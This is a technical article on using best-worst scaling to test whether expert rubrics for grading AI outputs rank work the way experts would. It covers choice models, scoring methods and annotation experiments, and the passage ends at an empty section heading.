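# Best-worst scaling as a test of expert rubrics

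## What expert rubrics and best-worst scaling are

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Schools have marked essays this way for decades, and the makers of AI benchmarks now pay doctors, lawyers and biologists to write rubrics for tasks that have no single right answer. Best-worst scaling comes from the study of consumer choice. People look at a small set of items, pick the best and the worst, and then do the same with another set. Having experts choose between pieces of work in this way is one way to test whether a rubric measures quality.

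### How a rubric turns work into a number

Suppose a small charity keeps £200,000 in an ordinary bank account. It sends an AI system its budget, bank letters and grant agreements, and asks for a one-page memo on whether to move the money into a two-year fixed deposit. The memo is the output, and an accountant who knows such charities has written five criteria for it.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the memo meet it? | Points |
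|---|---|---|---|
| States how much cash the charity will need in the next six months | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Compares the yearly interest on the two accounts in pounds | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Names the penalty for early withdrawal | +4 | No | 0 |
| Ends with a clear recommendation | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Quotes an interest rate that appears in none of the documents | −6 | Yes | −6 |

A criterion is one line of the rubric, here a statement that an output either meets or does not. Its weight is the number of points at stake. A negative weight marks a fault, so the memo loses six points for "meeting" the last line. The score is the points earned divided by the most that any output could earn, which is the sum of the positive weights: 10 out of 20, or 0.5. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 when the output meets it and 0 when it does not, then

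$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

A flawless memo scores 1. A memo that earned no credit and whose only penalty was for an invented interest rate would score −0.3, so single outputs can score below zero.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades answers to health questions with this formula. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public re-implementation, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and each of its 5,000 conversations has its own criteria. In one example from the documentation, a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and is scared of needles. An answer earns 7 points for instructions on safety monitoring and 6 for addressing her fear, and loses 8 for making up clinical information.

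The whole benchmark has 48,562 such criteria, according to *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). That paper describes the same kind of work for law and finance, done at the company Scale AI. There, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 10 to 30 criteria each, 19,356 in all. Each criterion has a whole-number weight from −10 to 10, excluding zero. Its writer first chooses one of six levels, from "Critically Important" to "Critically Detrimental", and then a number within that level's band. The top band, 8 to 10, is for things without which the answer fails. Negative criteria can be quite specific. One penalises an answer for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

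Paying lawyers to check every new model's answers against thousands of criteria is impractical, so an automated grader does it. The grader is a language model that receives the conversation, the output and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the output meets that criterion. Akyürek and colleagues compared candidate graders with two human experts on 101 tasks and chose o4-mini, which agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.60 between o4-mini and the experts and 0.59 between the two experts. The grader is therefore a fair substitute for a second expert, though at a kappa of about 0.6 even two experts disagree fairly often about whether an output meets a criterion.

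A grader needs less expertise to apply an expert rubric because the criteria already contain it. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price et al., 2026) contrasts a general instruction to include all relevant clinical facts with a criterion that asks for the right acetaminophen dose for a user who weighs 50 kg. A grader would have to know medicine to apply the general instruction, but can apply the specific criterion mostly by reading.

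An older way to evaluate open-ended work is to have people vote between answers and build a leaderboard from the votes. Akyürek and colleagues find such rankings coarse, noisy and hard to learn from, because a lost vote doesn't show what was wrong with the answer, as a missed rubric criterion would. Testing a rubric against experts' choices also uses votes, but the voters are experts and their votes serve the narrower purpose of checking the rubric.

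### What the usual check leaves open

Rubric writers make mistakes, so benchmark makers have other experts review the criteria. In PRBench, experts who had not written the task marked each criterion in its rubric "agree" or "disagree" and gave a short written reason. They were to agree if the criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task. They agreed 93.9% of the time.

Other benchmarks do something similar. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, three experts voted on each rubric item, and an item needed two votes to be kept. For *LifeSciBench* (2026), Liu, Ho and colleagues recruited 453 reviewers, with an average of 12 years in their fields, to assess 750 life-science tasks whose rubrics contain 19,020 criteria. Of these reviewers, 96.6% agreed that the task they assessed was a strong evaluation item. Experts also scored a sample of outputs,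 but they used the same rubrics as the automated grader. This tests the grader but can't expose a fault in the rubric, since the experts and the grader would share it.

A high rate of agreement is good evidence that each criterion is sound, but only indirect evidence about the total score. In the charity example, one new memo might meet all four positive criteria, invent nothing and score 1. Another might notice that one of the grant agreements requires the charity to have the money available at 30 days' notice, and advise against the deposit for that reason. Because that settles the matter, the second memo never compares the interest on the two accounts, so it scores 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Any treasurer would prefer the second memo. Yet all five criteria are accurate and relevant, so a reviewer asked about each one would have no reason to disagree with any of them.

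The rubric in that case is missing a criterion, which a reviewer who goes line by line can easily overlook. Bad weights could cause the same problem, and the instructions for PRBench's reviewers covered construction, accuracy and relevance, but not the weights. The criteria may also be too easy to meet. The sample answer to the woman with diabetes earns 22 points out of 22, and any other answer that did the same four things without the two faults would tie with it, even if a physician thought it was much better.

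Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) point out in *PReMISE* that a rubric can sound reasonable and still produce a poor judge. An automated grader told to reward helpful, factual and clear answers may mark up a polished reply that promises customers 60 days to return electronics when the shop's policy allows only 30. The researchers therefore check separately whether the criteria are well formed and whether the rubric helps predict which answer people prefer, using pairwise comparisons for the second check. Their rubrics are meant for reuse across many prompts, but the distinction matters just as much for a rubric that serves a single task.

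Some benchmark makers do check a rubric's total scores. As part of its validation, *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, uses the rubric to score one piece by a human expert and one or more by a model. Reviewers then check whether the scores distinguish the better work from the worse. This is a much more direct test of the rubric, but it assumes that somebody already knows which piece is better.

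That assumption can fail. On a sample of HealthBench questions, Skalnes and colleagues compared physicians' answers with deliberately bad ones that a language model had written to satisfy the rubric for an unrelated question. The physician's answer scored higher on the expert rubric only about 60% of the time, with ties counted as failures. Skalnes and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the physicians' answers. They may well be right, since Inspect Evals lists a score of 0.13 for physicians who answered without AI help and 0.48 for those who worked with models from April 2025. But the 0.13 also comes from the rubrics, so we can't tell from it whether the answers are poor or the rubrics miss what is good in them. Somebody competent would have to read the answers and judge them without the rubric to find out.

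### What a reviewer sees

One way to collect such judgements is the best-worst question. A reviewer sees the charity's request and four memos labelled A to D, with no model names and no rubric. The reviewer is asked which memo is the best response to the request and which is the worst, and picks B as best and D as worst. The four memos form a set. Four is the most common size, but a set can have any number of items from three up.

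The format also works for things other than documents. *Introduction and overview of the book*, Jordan Louviere's opening chapter in a 2015 textbook on the method, gives the example of a trans-Pacific flight. Four airlines are listed in a column, with boxes on one side to tick the best and on the other to tick the worst. "Best" and "worst" stand for the two ends of whatever the researcher wants to measure, so "tallest" and "shortest" would also work.

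The more familiar alternative is a rating scale, where the reviewer reads one memo at a time and gives it, say, a number from 1 to 5. But people use the numbers differently. One reviewer may give a 3 to a memo they consider acceptable, while another gives a 3 to one they consider poor, and a generous reviewer may give everything a 4. Picking a best and a worst avoids these differences, but it doesn't show whether any of the memos are good. A reviewer who thinks all four are dreadful still has to name a best one, and Louviere warns that the best option in a set need not be acceptable. Best-worst scaling can therefore help check whether a rubric puts outputs in the right order, but it can't determine whether a score of 0.5 should count as a pass.

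In a pairwise comparison, the reviewer sees two memos and picks the better one. Four memos make six pairs, so comparing them all takes six questions. The single best-worst answer above settles five of those pairs, since B beats the other three and A and C both beat D. It doesn't show whether A or C is better. If the memos are long, the method saves less effort than the number of questions suggests, because the reviewer has to keep four memos in mind instead of two.

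A full ranking would also settle the last pair. The reviewer would put all four memos in order, choosing from 24 possible orders instead of the 12 possible answers to a best-worst question. The extra work is ordering the two middle memos, which may differ so little that the reviewer is close to guessing.

Pairwise comparison, full ranking and best-worst scaling are all forms of comparative judgement, in which people compare items instead of scoring each one alone. Findings about one form may not hold for the others, so a study showing that pairwise choices are more consistent than ratings does not show that best-worst choices are also more consistent.

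### Where the method came from, and two things it resembles

Louviere came up with best-worst scaling in 1987 at the University of Alberta because he was curious what he could do with people's bottom choices as well as their top ones. He made a small trial task and gave it to a PhD student, Tulin Erdem, who completed it and asked how it worked. Louviere didn't know, and he spent several years finding out. In the first paper, published in 1992, he and Adam Finn measured how much the public worried about food safety. The people in their sample worried very little, and this finding helped prevent an expensive campaign to reassure the public.

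Marketing journals rejected the follow-up papers through the 1990s. The method took hold in the 2000s, after Louviere and the mathematical psychologist Anthony Marley worked out a formal theory of how such choices reveal the values behind them, and after Sawtooth Software began selling a tool for running the surveys. Market researchers liked it because it avoided the trouble with rating scales. Health economists adopted it to measure what patients and the public value in care, and computational linguists later used it to score words and sentences for qualities such as how positive they sound. Many practitioners, especially in the United States, call it "maxdiff", a name Louviere dislikes because it properly belongs to one theory of how people make their two picks.

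Best-worst questions come in three kinds, which differ in what people choose between. In the object case, the original form, they choose between whole items, such as the four airlines or the four memos. According to *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling*, this form began as a replacement for ratings. In the profile case, people see a description of a single item and pick its best and worst features. For a $650 plane ticket with a six-hour journey and no stops, they might pick the direct flight as best and the fare as worst. In the multi-profile case, people choose between several such descriptions. A test of a rubric needs the object case, because asking an accountant to name the best and worst features of one memo would show something about what accountants value, but not which of four memos is the best.

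The "best worst method" is different from best-worst scaling, despite the similar name. Jafar Rezaei proposed it in 2015 as a way to set the weights of criteria in a decision. The decision-maker picks the most important and least important criteria and compares each with all the others on a scale such as 1 to 9. An optimisation routine then turns the answers into weights. Someone writing a rubric could use the method to choose between +5 and +8 for a criterion. It doesn't involve any outputs, so it can't show whether the finished rubric sorts them well.

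In the test, experts who have not seen the rubric pick the best and worst outputs from each set, and a grader, usually automated, scores the same outputs against the rubric. If the rubric captures what those experts value, the outputs they chose as best should score higher than the ones they chose as worst.

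## The theory of best-worst choices and how they become scores

An accountant who reads four memos might pick B as best and D as worst, whereas a rubric gives every memo a number. To compare the two, we need to know what the accountant's choices imply about all four memos, and how to combine the choices of accountants who disagree. The arithmetic is simple, but it rests on assumptions about how people choose, and experiments support some of these better than others.

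### What one answer settles

In a set of $k$ items, the best item beats the other $k-1$ and the worst item loses to the other $k-1$. Both counts include the pair made up of the best and the worst, so one answer settles

$$(k-1)+(k-1)-1 = 2k-3$$

of the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs in the set. For the four memos, this gives the familiar five pairs out of six, with only A and C still open.

| Items in the set | Pairs in the set | Pairs settled | Share settled | Pairs settled per item read |
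|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 83% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 1.40 |
| 6 | 15 | 9 | 60% | 1.50 |
| 10 | 45 | 17 | 38% | 1.70 |

Choosing the best and worst items in a set of three ranks all three. Larger sets settle more pairs per item read, but the gain shrinks quickly, the number never exceeds two, and the reviewer has to keep more items in mind. Sets of four or five are a sensible compromise for words or airlines, but there is a good case for sets of three when the items are long documents.

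The five settled pairs give less information than five separate pairwise comparisons. Five separate comparisons have 32 possible outcomes, while a best-worst choice among four items has only 12. If the accountant overlooks a blunder in memo B and picks it as best, all three of B's wins are wrong, whereas someone comparing B with each rival in turn would have three chances to notice the blunder. An analyst who enters the five pairs as independent votes will therefore make the results look more certain than they are.

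### Latent quality and error

Experts disagree with each other, and the same expert may choose differently next week, so a theory of these choices has to leave room for chance. The usual way is to suppose that each item $i$ has a latent quality $u_i$, which nobody observes, and that a reviewer's impression of it on a particular occasion is

$$U_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The reviewer picks the item with the highest $U_i$ as best. The error $\varepsilon_i$ covers whatever varies from one occasion to the next, such as a hurried reading, a missed sentence or this reviewer's dislike of bullet points. Economists call this model random utility theory. *Testing the stability of utility parameters* (Giergiczny, Dekker and colleagues, 2017) applies it to choices between holidays and between train services, and builds $u_i$ from an option's features, such as its price. We can instead give each whole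 memo its own number.

The formula for the choices depends on the shape of the error. If the errors follow the type I extreme value distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, the probability that a reviewer picks item $i$ as best is

$$P(i\ \text{best}) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

This is the logit model. With only two items, a gap of 0.1 in latent quality means about 52% of reviewers prefer the better one, and a gap of 2 means about 88% do. So the amount of disagreement about two items measures how far apart they are in quality.

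The probabilities depend only on the differences between the values, so adding 10 to every $u_i$ doesn't change them. The scale therefore has no natural zero, which is why a best-worst test can't show whether any of the memos are good. The unit isn't fixed either, because reviewers who choose more consistently produce larger gaps between the same memos. A gap of 1 from a panel of accountants can't be compared directly with a gap of 1 from a panel of lawyers.

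### Two models of the two picks

The logit formula covers one pick, and a best-worst answer contains two. Marley and Louviere (2005), in *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices*, worked out three overlapping classes of models for such answers. The best known model is maxdiff. The probability that a reviewer picks $i$ as best and $j$ as worst is

$$P(i,j) = \frac{e^{u_i-u_j}}{\sum_{k\neq l} e^{u_k-u_l}}$$

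where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the set, so for four items it has 12 terms.

Suppose the latent qualities are 1 for memo B, 0.5 for A, 0 for C and −0.5 for D. For the answer "B best, D worst", the numerator is $e^{1.5}$, or 4.48. The 12 terms in the denominator add up to 17.64, so the probability is 0.254. A reviewer who guessed at random would give this answer one time in 12, or with probability 0.083. The opposite answer, "D best, B worst", has a probability of 0.013.

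Taken literally, maxdiff describes a reviewer who considers all 12 ordered pairs and chooses the one with the greatest difference. Louviere, Marley and Terry Flynn, who wrote the textbook on the method, presented it for 14 years and met almost nobody who admitted to choosing that way. But the same formula follows from a less demanding procedure, in which the reviewer picks a best item and a worst item independently, each by a logit rule, and starts again if both picks are the same item.

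Most people say they choose in sequence, and the sequential model follows that description. The reviewer picks the best of all four and then the worst of the remaining three:

$$P(i,j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{k} e^{u_k}} \times \frac{e^{-u_j}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-u_k}}$$

For the same memos, the probability of picking B as best is 0.455, and the probability of then picking D as worst from the remaining three is 0.506. Multiplying them gives a probability of 0.230 for "B best, D worst". A version in which the worst pick comes first also gives 0.230, because the four values are evenly spaced, but the two versions differ slightly on other answers. For example, "B best, C worst" has a probability of 0.140 if the best pick comes first and 0.151 if the worst pick does.

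A third model assumes that the reviewer forms a single noisy impression of each memo and reports the highest and the lowest. With extreme value errors, this model gives the answer "B best, D worst" a probability of 0.246. The three models describe quite different ways of choosing, but their probabilities all fall between 0.23 and 0.25, so anyone who only wants to rank four memos can use whichever is convenient. When both picks appear on one screen and nobody records which came first, Giergiczny and colleagues recommend maxdiff, because a sequential model would need an arbitrary assumption about the order.

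### From picks to scores

The simplest way to turn many answers into numbers needs no model at all. If item $i$ appears $n_i$ times, and reviewers pick it as best $b_i$ times and as worst $w_i$ times, its counting score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - w_i}{n_i}$$

A memo that appears eight times and is picked as best five times and as worst once scores $(5-1)/8 = 0.5$. Scores run from −1, for an item always picked as worst, to 1, for an item always picked as best.

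Mohammad (2017), in *Word Affect Intensities*, used this score to measure how strongly English words convey emotions such as anger. One sample question lists "tree", "grrr", "boiling" and "vexed", with "boiling" as the angriest and "tree" as the least angry. Mohammad then moved the scores onto a scale from 0 to 1, on which the 0.5 above would become 0.75. "Outraged" scored 0.964, "defiant" 0.578 and "ultimatum" 0.439. It would be hard to get a distinction as fine as the one between "defiant" and "ultimatum" by asking people to give each word a number.

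Such a crude count works because of the form of the maxdiff model. Multiply the probabilities of all the answers together and take the logarithm, and the result is

$$\sum_i u_i\,(b_i - w_i) - \sum_{\text{answers}} \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the denominator of the maxdiff formula for the set in question. The people's choices enter only through $b_i - w_i$. Once we know which items appeared together, the best-minus-worst counts therefore contain everything in the answers that bears on the latent qualities. Marley and Pihlens (2012), in *Models of best–worst choice and ranking among multiattribute options (profiles)*, prove a result of this kind for options that consist of several features.

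In the example with four memos, reviewers who follow maxdiff pick B as best 50% of the time and as worst 7% of the time, so its expected counting score is 0.43. The scores of A, C and D are 0.13, −0.13 and −0.43. The order is right, and the equal gaps in latent quality become nearly equal gaps in score of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.30.

Counting ignores the strength of the competition. Memo C, with a latent quality of 0, has an expected score of −0.13 in this set. The same memo would have an expected score of 0.43 in a set with three memos whose values are −0.5, −1 and −1.5. A fitted model avoids this problem by estimating the values of all the items together, so that an item gets more credit for beating a strong rival than a weak one. It also gives margins of error. A fitted model is clearly better when some items appear more often than others or happen to be compared with weaker ones. Counting is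 enough to rank four memos if every reviewer sees all four, because the competition is then the same throughout.

Fitted models can produce infinite estimates when there are few answers. If all five accountants on a panel pick memo B as best, the best-fitting value of $u_B$ is infinitely large. Software usually pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which is reasonable, but the results then depend partly on how strongly it does so.

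Neither method can distinguish a mediocre item from a controversial one if it uses only the difference between the best and worst counts. A memo picked as best four times and as worst four times has a counting score of 0, and so does a memo that nobody ever picks. These cases are very different for a rubric, because experts agree that the second memo is middling, while the first probably does something that half of them admire and half strongly dislike. Reporting the two counts separately shows the difference and requires no extra data.

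### Which items to show together

An item's counts depend on which other items it appears with, so researchers try to give every item a fair mix of comparisons. In a balanced incomplete block design, every item appears in the same number of sets, and every pair of items appears together the same number of times. For example, eight memos can be arranged in fourteen sets of four so that each memo appears in seven sets and each pair appears together in three. Because all items appear equally often, reviewers also can't use frequency to guess which ones the researcher cares about.

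With many items, full balance is impractical. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017), in *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, had 1,701 tweets to score for anger. They would have needed about 241,000 sets of four for every pair of tweets to appear together once. Instead, they made two sets per tweet at random, with each tweet in eight sets and no two tweets together more than once. Only about 1.4% of the possible pairs appeared together, but each tweet appeared with 24 different tweets. Ideally, some of those would be calm and others furious, so that a tweet's share of wins shows where it falls on the whole range. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez couldn't arrange this because nobody knows how angry the tweets are before the scoring, so they relied on chance.

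A common rule is to make 1.5 to 2 sets of four per item, so that each item appears in six to eight sets. Mohammad reports that two sets per item, with three people answering each, are enough for reliable scores. But that rule comes from experience with short texts. Forty memos would need 80 sets and, with three accountants answering each, 240 answers. Each answer requires reading four memos, so at three minutes a memo the task would take 48 hours of accountants' time, or less if they remember memos from earlier sets. With only four memos, the rule doesn't apply because only one set is possible, and any repetition has to come from asking more people.

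### Disagreement and split-half reliability

Mohammad explains that disagreement between people can make best-worst scores more accurate. If two words in a set are almost equally angry, some people will pick one and some the other, so the two words correctly get similar scores. If everyone had to pick the same word, the scores would show a difference that isn't there. Researchers who collect labels usually treat low agreement as a bad sign, but this would be a mistake for best-worst choices.

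Some disagreements aren't useful, though, because some people click at random. To catch them, Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez answered about 5% of the questions in advance and mixed these check questions in with the others. Anyone who got fewer than 70% of the check questions right could not continue, and all of that person's answers were discarded. They accepted more than one answer when more than one was reasonable, so people weren't penalized for disagreeing about close items.

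A better check on the data as a whole is split-half reliability, which estimates how closely the scores would match if the researchers collected the answers again. They randomly split the answers to each set into two halves, score every item using each half, and correlate the two lists of scores. They repeat this with new random splits, often 100 times, and average the correlations. A correlation of 1 means that the two halves give the items the same relative scores, and 0 means that the two lists have no linear relationship.

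For the words, with four answers to each set, Mohammad found correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. For the tweets, with three answers to each set, Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez found 0.80 for anger, 0.85 for fear and sadness, and 0.88 for joy. Part of the difference comes from the number of answers, and part presumably from the material, because a whole tweet is harder to judge than a word. These figures slightly underestimate the reliability of the full scores, since each list of scores uses only half of the data. A standard correction, which treats the halves as equal in size, would raise 0.80 to about 0.89.

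A high correlation can still be misleading. Both halves in this procedure contain the same sets, so an item that happened to face weak rivals looks strong in both. The same people can also contribute to both halves. That hardly matters when 50 to 75 people answer the questions about an emotion, as they did for Mohammad's words. But if a panel has only four accountants who each judge every set, their personal tastes will affect both halves and inflate the correlation. Putting two accountants in each half would be a stricter test, and would come closer to showing whether a different panel would have chosen the same memos, which is what one wants to know about a rubric. The correlation also depends on the items. Almost any panel will produce a high correlation on four memos if one is excellent and another is nonsense.

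Reliability indicates how much noise is in the choices, but it can't show what the choices measure. If all accountants are biased towards long memos, they will favor them very consistently.

### Whether best and worst picks reflect one scale

Reviewers may use different standards to pick the best memo and the worst. An accountant might choose the best memo for its insight and the worst for a blunder, and a memo can have both. The models above give each item one value, which implies that whatever leads reviewers to pick a memo as best also keeps them from picking it as worst. If reviewers use two standards, best-minus-worst scores would mix them.

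The most favourable evidence comes from *The best of times and the worst of times are interchangeable* (Hawkins, Marley and colleagues, 2014), which reports two experiments in which people judged the areas of shapes or chose between mobile phones. Some tasks asked only for the best option, some only for the worst, and some for both. People's best and worst preferences were the same in all versions. If people often picked an option as best, they rarely picked it as worst, and this held for individuals as well as for the group. The researchers also fitted a model that predicts both choices and response times. It worked well when they assumed that an item's strength as a worst pick is the reverse of its strength as a best pick. They concluded that both kinds of choice come from a single scale.

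Hawkins's co-authors include Marley, Flynn and Louviere, who helped develop the method, so this is also the best reply its developers have given to their critics. The reply is strong for the tasks they studied, but the area of a shape is essentially one-dimensional, and a mobile phone is still much simpler than a financial memo.

*Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks* (Dyachenko, Reczek and Allenby, 2014) came to the opposite conclusion, that best and worst picks do not come from the same process. In a national survey about hair care concerns, people were surer about what they liked least than about what they liked most. Allowing for this led to different recommendations for a manager than the usual models gave. According to Giergiczny and colleagues, this was the profile case, in which people choose between features of one thing, so the result may not carry over to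 choices between whole outputs.

Giergiczny and colleagues studied the multi-profile case, in which each option is a complete description. They asked 822 students at the University of Warsaw to choose between holidays, four at a time, in nine sessions over a month. Researchers can use such choices to estimate how much extra people would pay for a feature. Based on all the picks in the best-worst sessions, the students would pay about 238 zloty more for a hotel than for a campsite. If best and worst picks reflect one scale, each kind of pick should give the same amounts.

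Of the 16 amounts, eight differed significantly between the best picks and the worst picks, and most of these were higher for the best picks. The practical effect was smaller, since only four amounts changed significantly when the researchers combined all the picks instead of using the best ones alone. The same number changed in other sessions, where the students picked the best holiday, then the best of the rest, and so on, without ever naming a worst. So the problem seems to come from asking people for any choice beyond their first, and the word "worst" seems to matter little.

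Two British surveys in the same paper are closer to the usual best-worst question, since people named the best and the worst of three options on one screen. In the larger one, 916 rail commuters chose between train services. The estimated values of wifi and ticket type were positive for best picks but negative for worst picks, although some of these estimates were too uncertain to be reliable. In the other, 391 rail and bus commuters chose between routes. The average length of delays mattered more when they picked the best route, while crowding and the frequency of delays mattered more when they picked the worst. Giergiczny and colleagues suggest that people looking for the worst option may pay more attention to what makes an experience bad.

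Something similar could easily happen with memos. An invented interest rate might matter a lot when accountants pick the worst memo but hardly at all when they pick the best, because none of the contenders for best has one. A rubric with positive and negative weights adds together the reasons for picking a memo as best and the reasons for picking it as worst, and so does a best-minus-worst score.

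Krucien, Sicsic and Ryan (2019), in *For better or worse*, tested this with separate groups, as Hawkins and colleagues had done in some of their tasks. People with chronic pain chose between three programmes of support for managing it. The researchers randomly assigned 156 of them to questions about only the best programme and 155 to questions about only the worst. People would pay about £16 for better information judging by the best picks, but only a little over half that judging by the worst picks, which were also less consistent. These results are hard to reconcile with a single scale, but the researchers point out that they had deliberately made the options similar to get the most statistical information from each answer, which made the choices harder. They also expect worst picks to do better in some other areas, such as judgements about states of health. An earlier study does not support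 this expectation for best-worst questions in general. Krucien, Watson and Ryan (2017), in *Is Best–Worst Scaling Suitable for Health State Valuation*, compared best-worst answers about the dimensions of health with an ordinary choice experiment and found that the two methods agreed poorly and sometimes gave opposite preferences.

These findings are less of a problem for someone testing a rubric than for an economist. The economist wants to know what people will buy, which depends on their first choice, and needs the exact weight of each feature. Giergiczny and colleagues acknowledge that their objection matters less if the aim is to describe people's preferences as a whole. The tester mainly wants to know which outputs are better than which others, and even the critics' data are fairly reassuring about that. But it would be rash to use pooled best and worst picks to work out how many points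 an individual criterion deserves. A simple precaution is to compute separate scores from the best picks and the worst picks. If both put the outputs in much the same order, one scale is a fair description.

### Whether the order of the questions matters

Ideally, the result would be the same whether reviewers chose the best item or the worst item first. The most direct evidence comes from the Warsaw students, who ranked four holidays at a time in two ways. In some sessions they picked the best, then the worst of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. In others they picked the best each time until only one was left. Giergiczny and colleagues compared the whole group's choices and found that the top holiday matched in 93.8% of cases, the bottom one in 93.9% and the entire order in 86.4%. The remaining differences were no larger than one would expect by chance, so the format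 made almost no difference to the group's ranking. However, the students answered different questions in the two formats, so the study did not compare how the same student ranked the same holidays in both.

In a third kind of session, the students could make their picks in any order. They started with the best holiday in about 90% of cases, and in 73% they picked the best remaining holiday each time. Only 11% of the rankings followed the order best, worst, best. If people found it easier to alternate between best and worst, as supporters of best-worst scaling often say, they would probably do it more often when free to choose.

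Dyachenko and colleagues found, by contrast, that people are more likely to settle on the worst option first. The two results may be compatible, because Dyachenko and colleagues suggest that a person may identify the worst item before clicking on the best one. The British surveys fit this idea. When each pick had its own weights, a model in which commuters chose the worst option first matched the answers in both surveys better than one in which they chose the best first. But a better fit is indirect evidence of how the commuters chose, whereas the researchers could see the students' clicks.

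It is also unclear whether the best or the worst pick is more reliable. The hair-care survey suggests the worst, the pain study suggests the best, and the Warsaw students were about equally consistent in both. The students' choices between the two middle holidays were far noisier than either of those picks, which supports leaving the middle pair unranked in a best-worst question. But when Giergiczny and colleagues recoded the answers from one format as if they came from the other, the pattern of noise changed to match the new coding. Part of the psychological advantage that earlier researchers had attributed to best-worst questions was therefore a product of the statistical model.

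A more serious worry is that asking people for the worst item makes their choice of the best less reliable. In the pain study, a third group of 517 people answered both questions, and their best picks were less consistent than those of people who named only the best. They also seemed to take more shortcuts. The share who appeared to consider all the features fell from 36% to 1%, and the share who appeared to ignore the cost rose from 64% to 92%. However, Krucien and colleagues recruited this group four months before the other two, and they acknowledge that ignoring the cost looks the same in the data as caring little about it. Hawkins and colleagues found no such effect with shapes and phones.

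Even if there is some harm, the extra answers may be worth it. *Two for the price of one* (2022) compares ways to collect more than a first choice. It favours best-best questions and full rankings over best-worst questions, although all three give more precise estimates than first choices alone. Like the pain study, it concerns choices between described options, used to measure the value of the options' features. For expert reviewers, it seems wise to fix the order of the questions so that everyone at least follows the same procedure. The software can prompt for the best output, grey it out and then prompt for the worst. A more cautious researcher would have half of the reviewers start with the worst and compare the results.

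### Whether the other items change the choice

In the logit model, the odds between two items don't depend on what else is in the set. If reviewers are twice as likely to choose A as B for best, that ratio stays the same whatever C and D are. As described earlier, strong competitors lower an item's count. This happens even when the model is correct, and a fitted model can allow for it. But if C and D change the odds between A and B, the model is wrong.

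Near-duplicates are the clearest example. Suppose memos A and B are equally good, so each is picked as best half the time. Now add a third memo that is almost a copy of A. Under the logit model, each of the three should get a third of the picks. In practice, one would expect B to keep its half while A and its near-copy share the other half. B then looks twice as good as A, although neither has changed. Worst picks have the same problem, since a poor memo with a near-copy gets only about half the worst picks it would get alone. This could well happen in a test of AI outputs, because a system prompted twice may write nearly the same memo.

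Two other effects are less obvious. An item can gain from appearing with a similar but slightly worse one, because it looks good by comparison. A middling item can also gain from appearing between two extremes, as a one-page memo might between a single paragraph and a ten-page report. Psychologists have found all three effects in choices between consumer products and in judgements of size, so they seem to be a general feature of how people choose. But we can't tell from those experiments how large the effects are when experts compare long documents.

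*Probabilistic models of set-dependent and attribute-level best–worst choice*, by Marley, Flynn and Louviere, describes models that allow for such effects by giving a value to the set as a whole as well as to each item in it. To estimate how the other items in a set affect an item, though, a researcher has to show that item in different sets. If there are only four memos and every accountant sees all four together, no model can separate the quality of memo B from the effect of the other three. The researcher would have to collect a few more memos, leave out the near-copies and vary which ones appear together.

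## Annotation experiments comparing best-worst choices with ratings

The main argument for using best-worst questions instead of a rating scale is that different people use the numbers on a scale differently. To find out how much that matters, researchers have had people judge the same words, faces or short texts both ways.

### The same words judged both ways

Later studies usually build on an experiment by Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*. Native English speakers in the United States judged online how positive or negative 3,207 English terms are. Of these terms, 1,621 were single words and 1,586 were short phrases that combined such words with a negator like "never", a modal verb like "might" or an adverb of degree like "very".

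In one version, twenty people rated each term from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), and the term's score was the average rating. In the other, people saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. Each term appeared in eight different sets, ten people answered each set, and the counting score turned their picks into numbers. Each version used 20 answers per term, or 64,140 in all.

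Kiritchenko and Mohammad then compared split-half reliability, the correlation between scores from two random halves of the answers. With about 32,000 answers in each half, it was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. Both figures are excellent, and the difference is too small to justify choosing a method by itself. But few projects can afford twenty answers per item, and the gap was much wider with five or fewer answers per term. Best-worst choices reached 0.95 with three answers per term in each half, whereas ratings needed ten.

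The type of term mattered even more than the number of answers.

| Terms | Number | Best-worst reliability | Rating reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with an adverb of degree | 724 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Phrases with a modal verb | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negator | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Negative phrases with a negator | 326 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Positive phrases with a negator | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

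The last row contains phrases such as "not hurt" and "nothing wrong", and their ratings were almost unrepeatable. This is partly because correlations shrink when items are similar, and these 83 mildly positive phrases don't differ much. But by a rough calculation, the narrower range alone would have lowered the ratings' reliability only to about 0.6. People also found these phrases hard to rate, and their ratings of them varied more than their ratings of other terms.

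For the full list, the scores from the two methods correlated at 0.93, so either method would have given a researcher much the same order. For the positive phrases with a negator, the correlation was −0.05. Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that the methods diverge more as the items become more complex. If that pattern continues beyond phrases, it is a reason to use best-worst scaling for memos, since they are much more complex than a phrase like "nothing wrong".

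### Why the ratings were less repeatable

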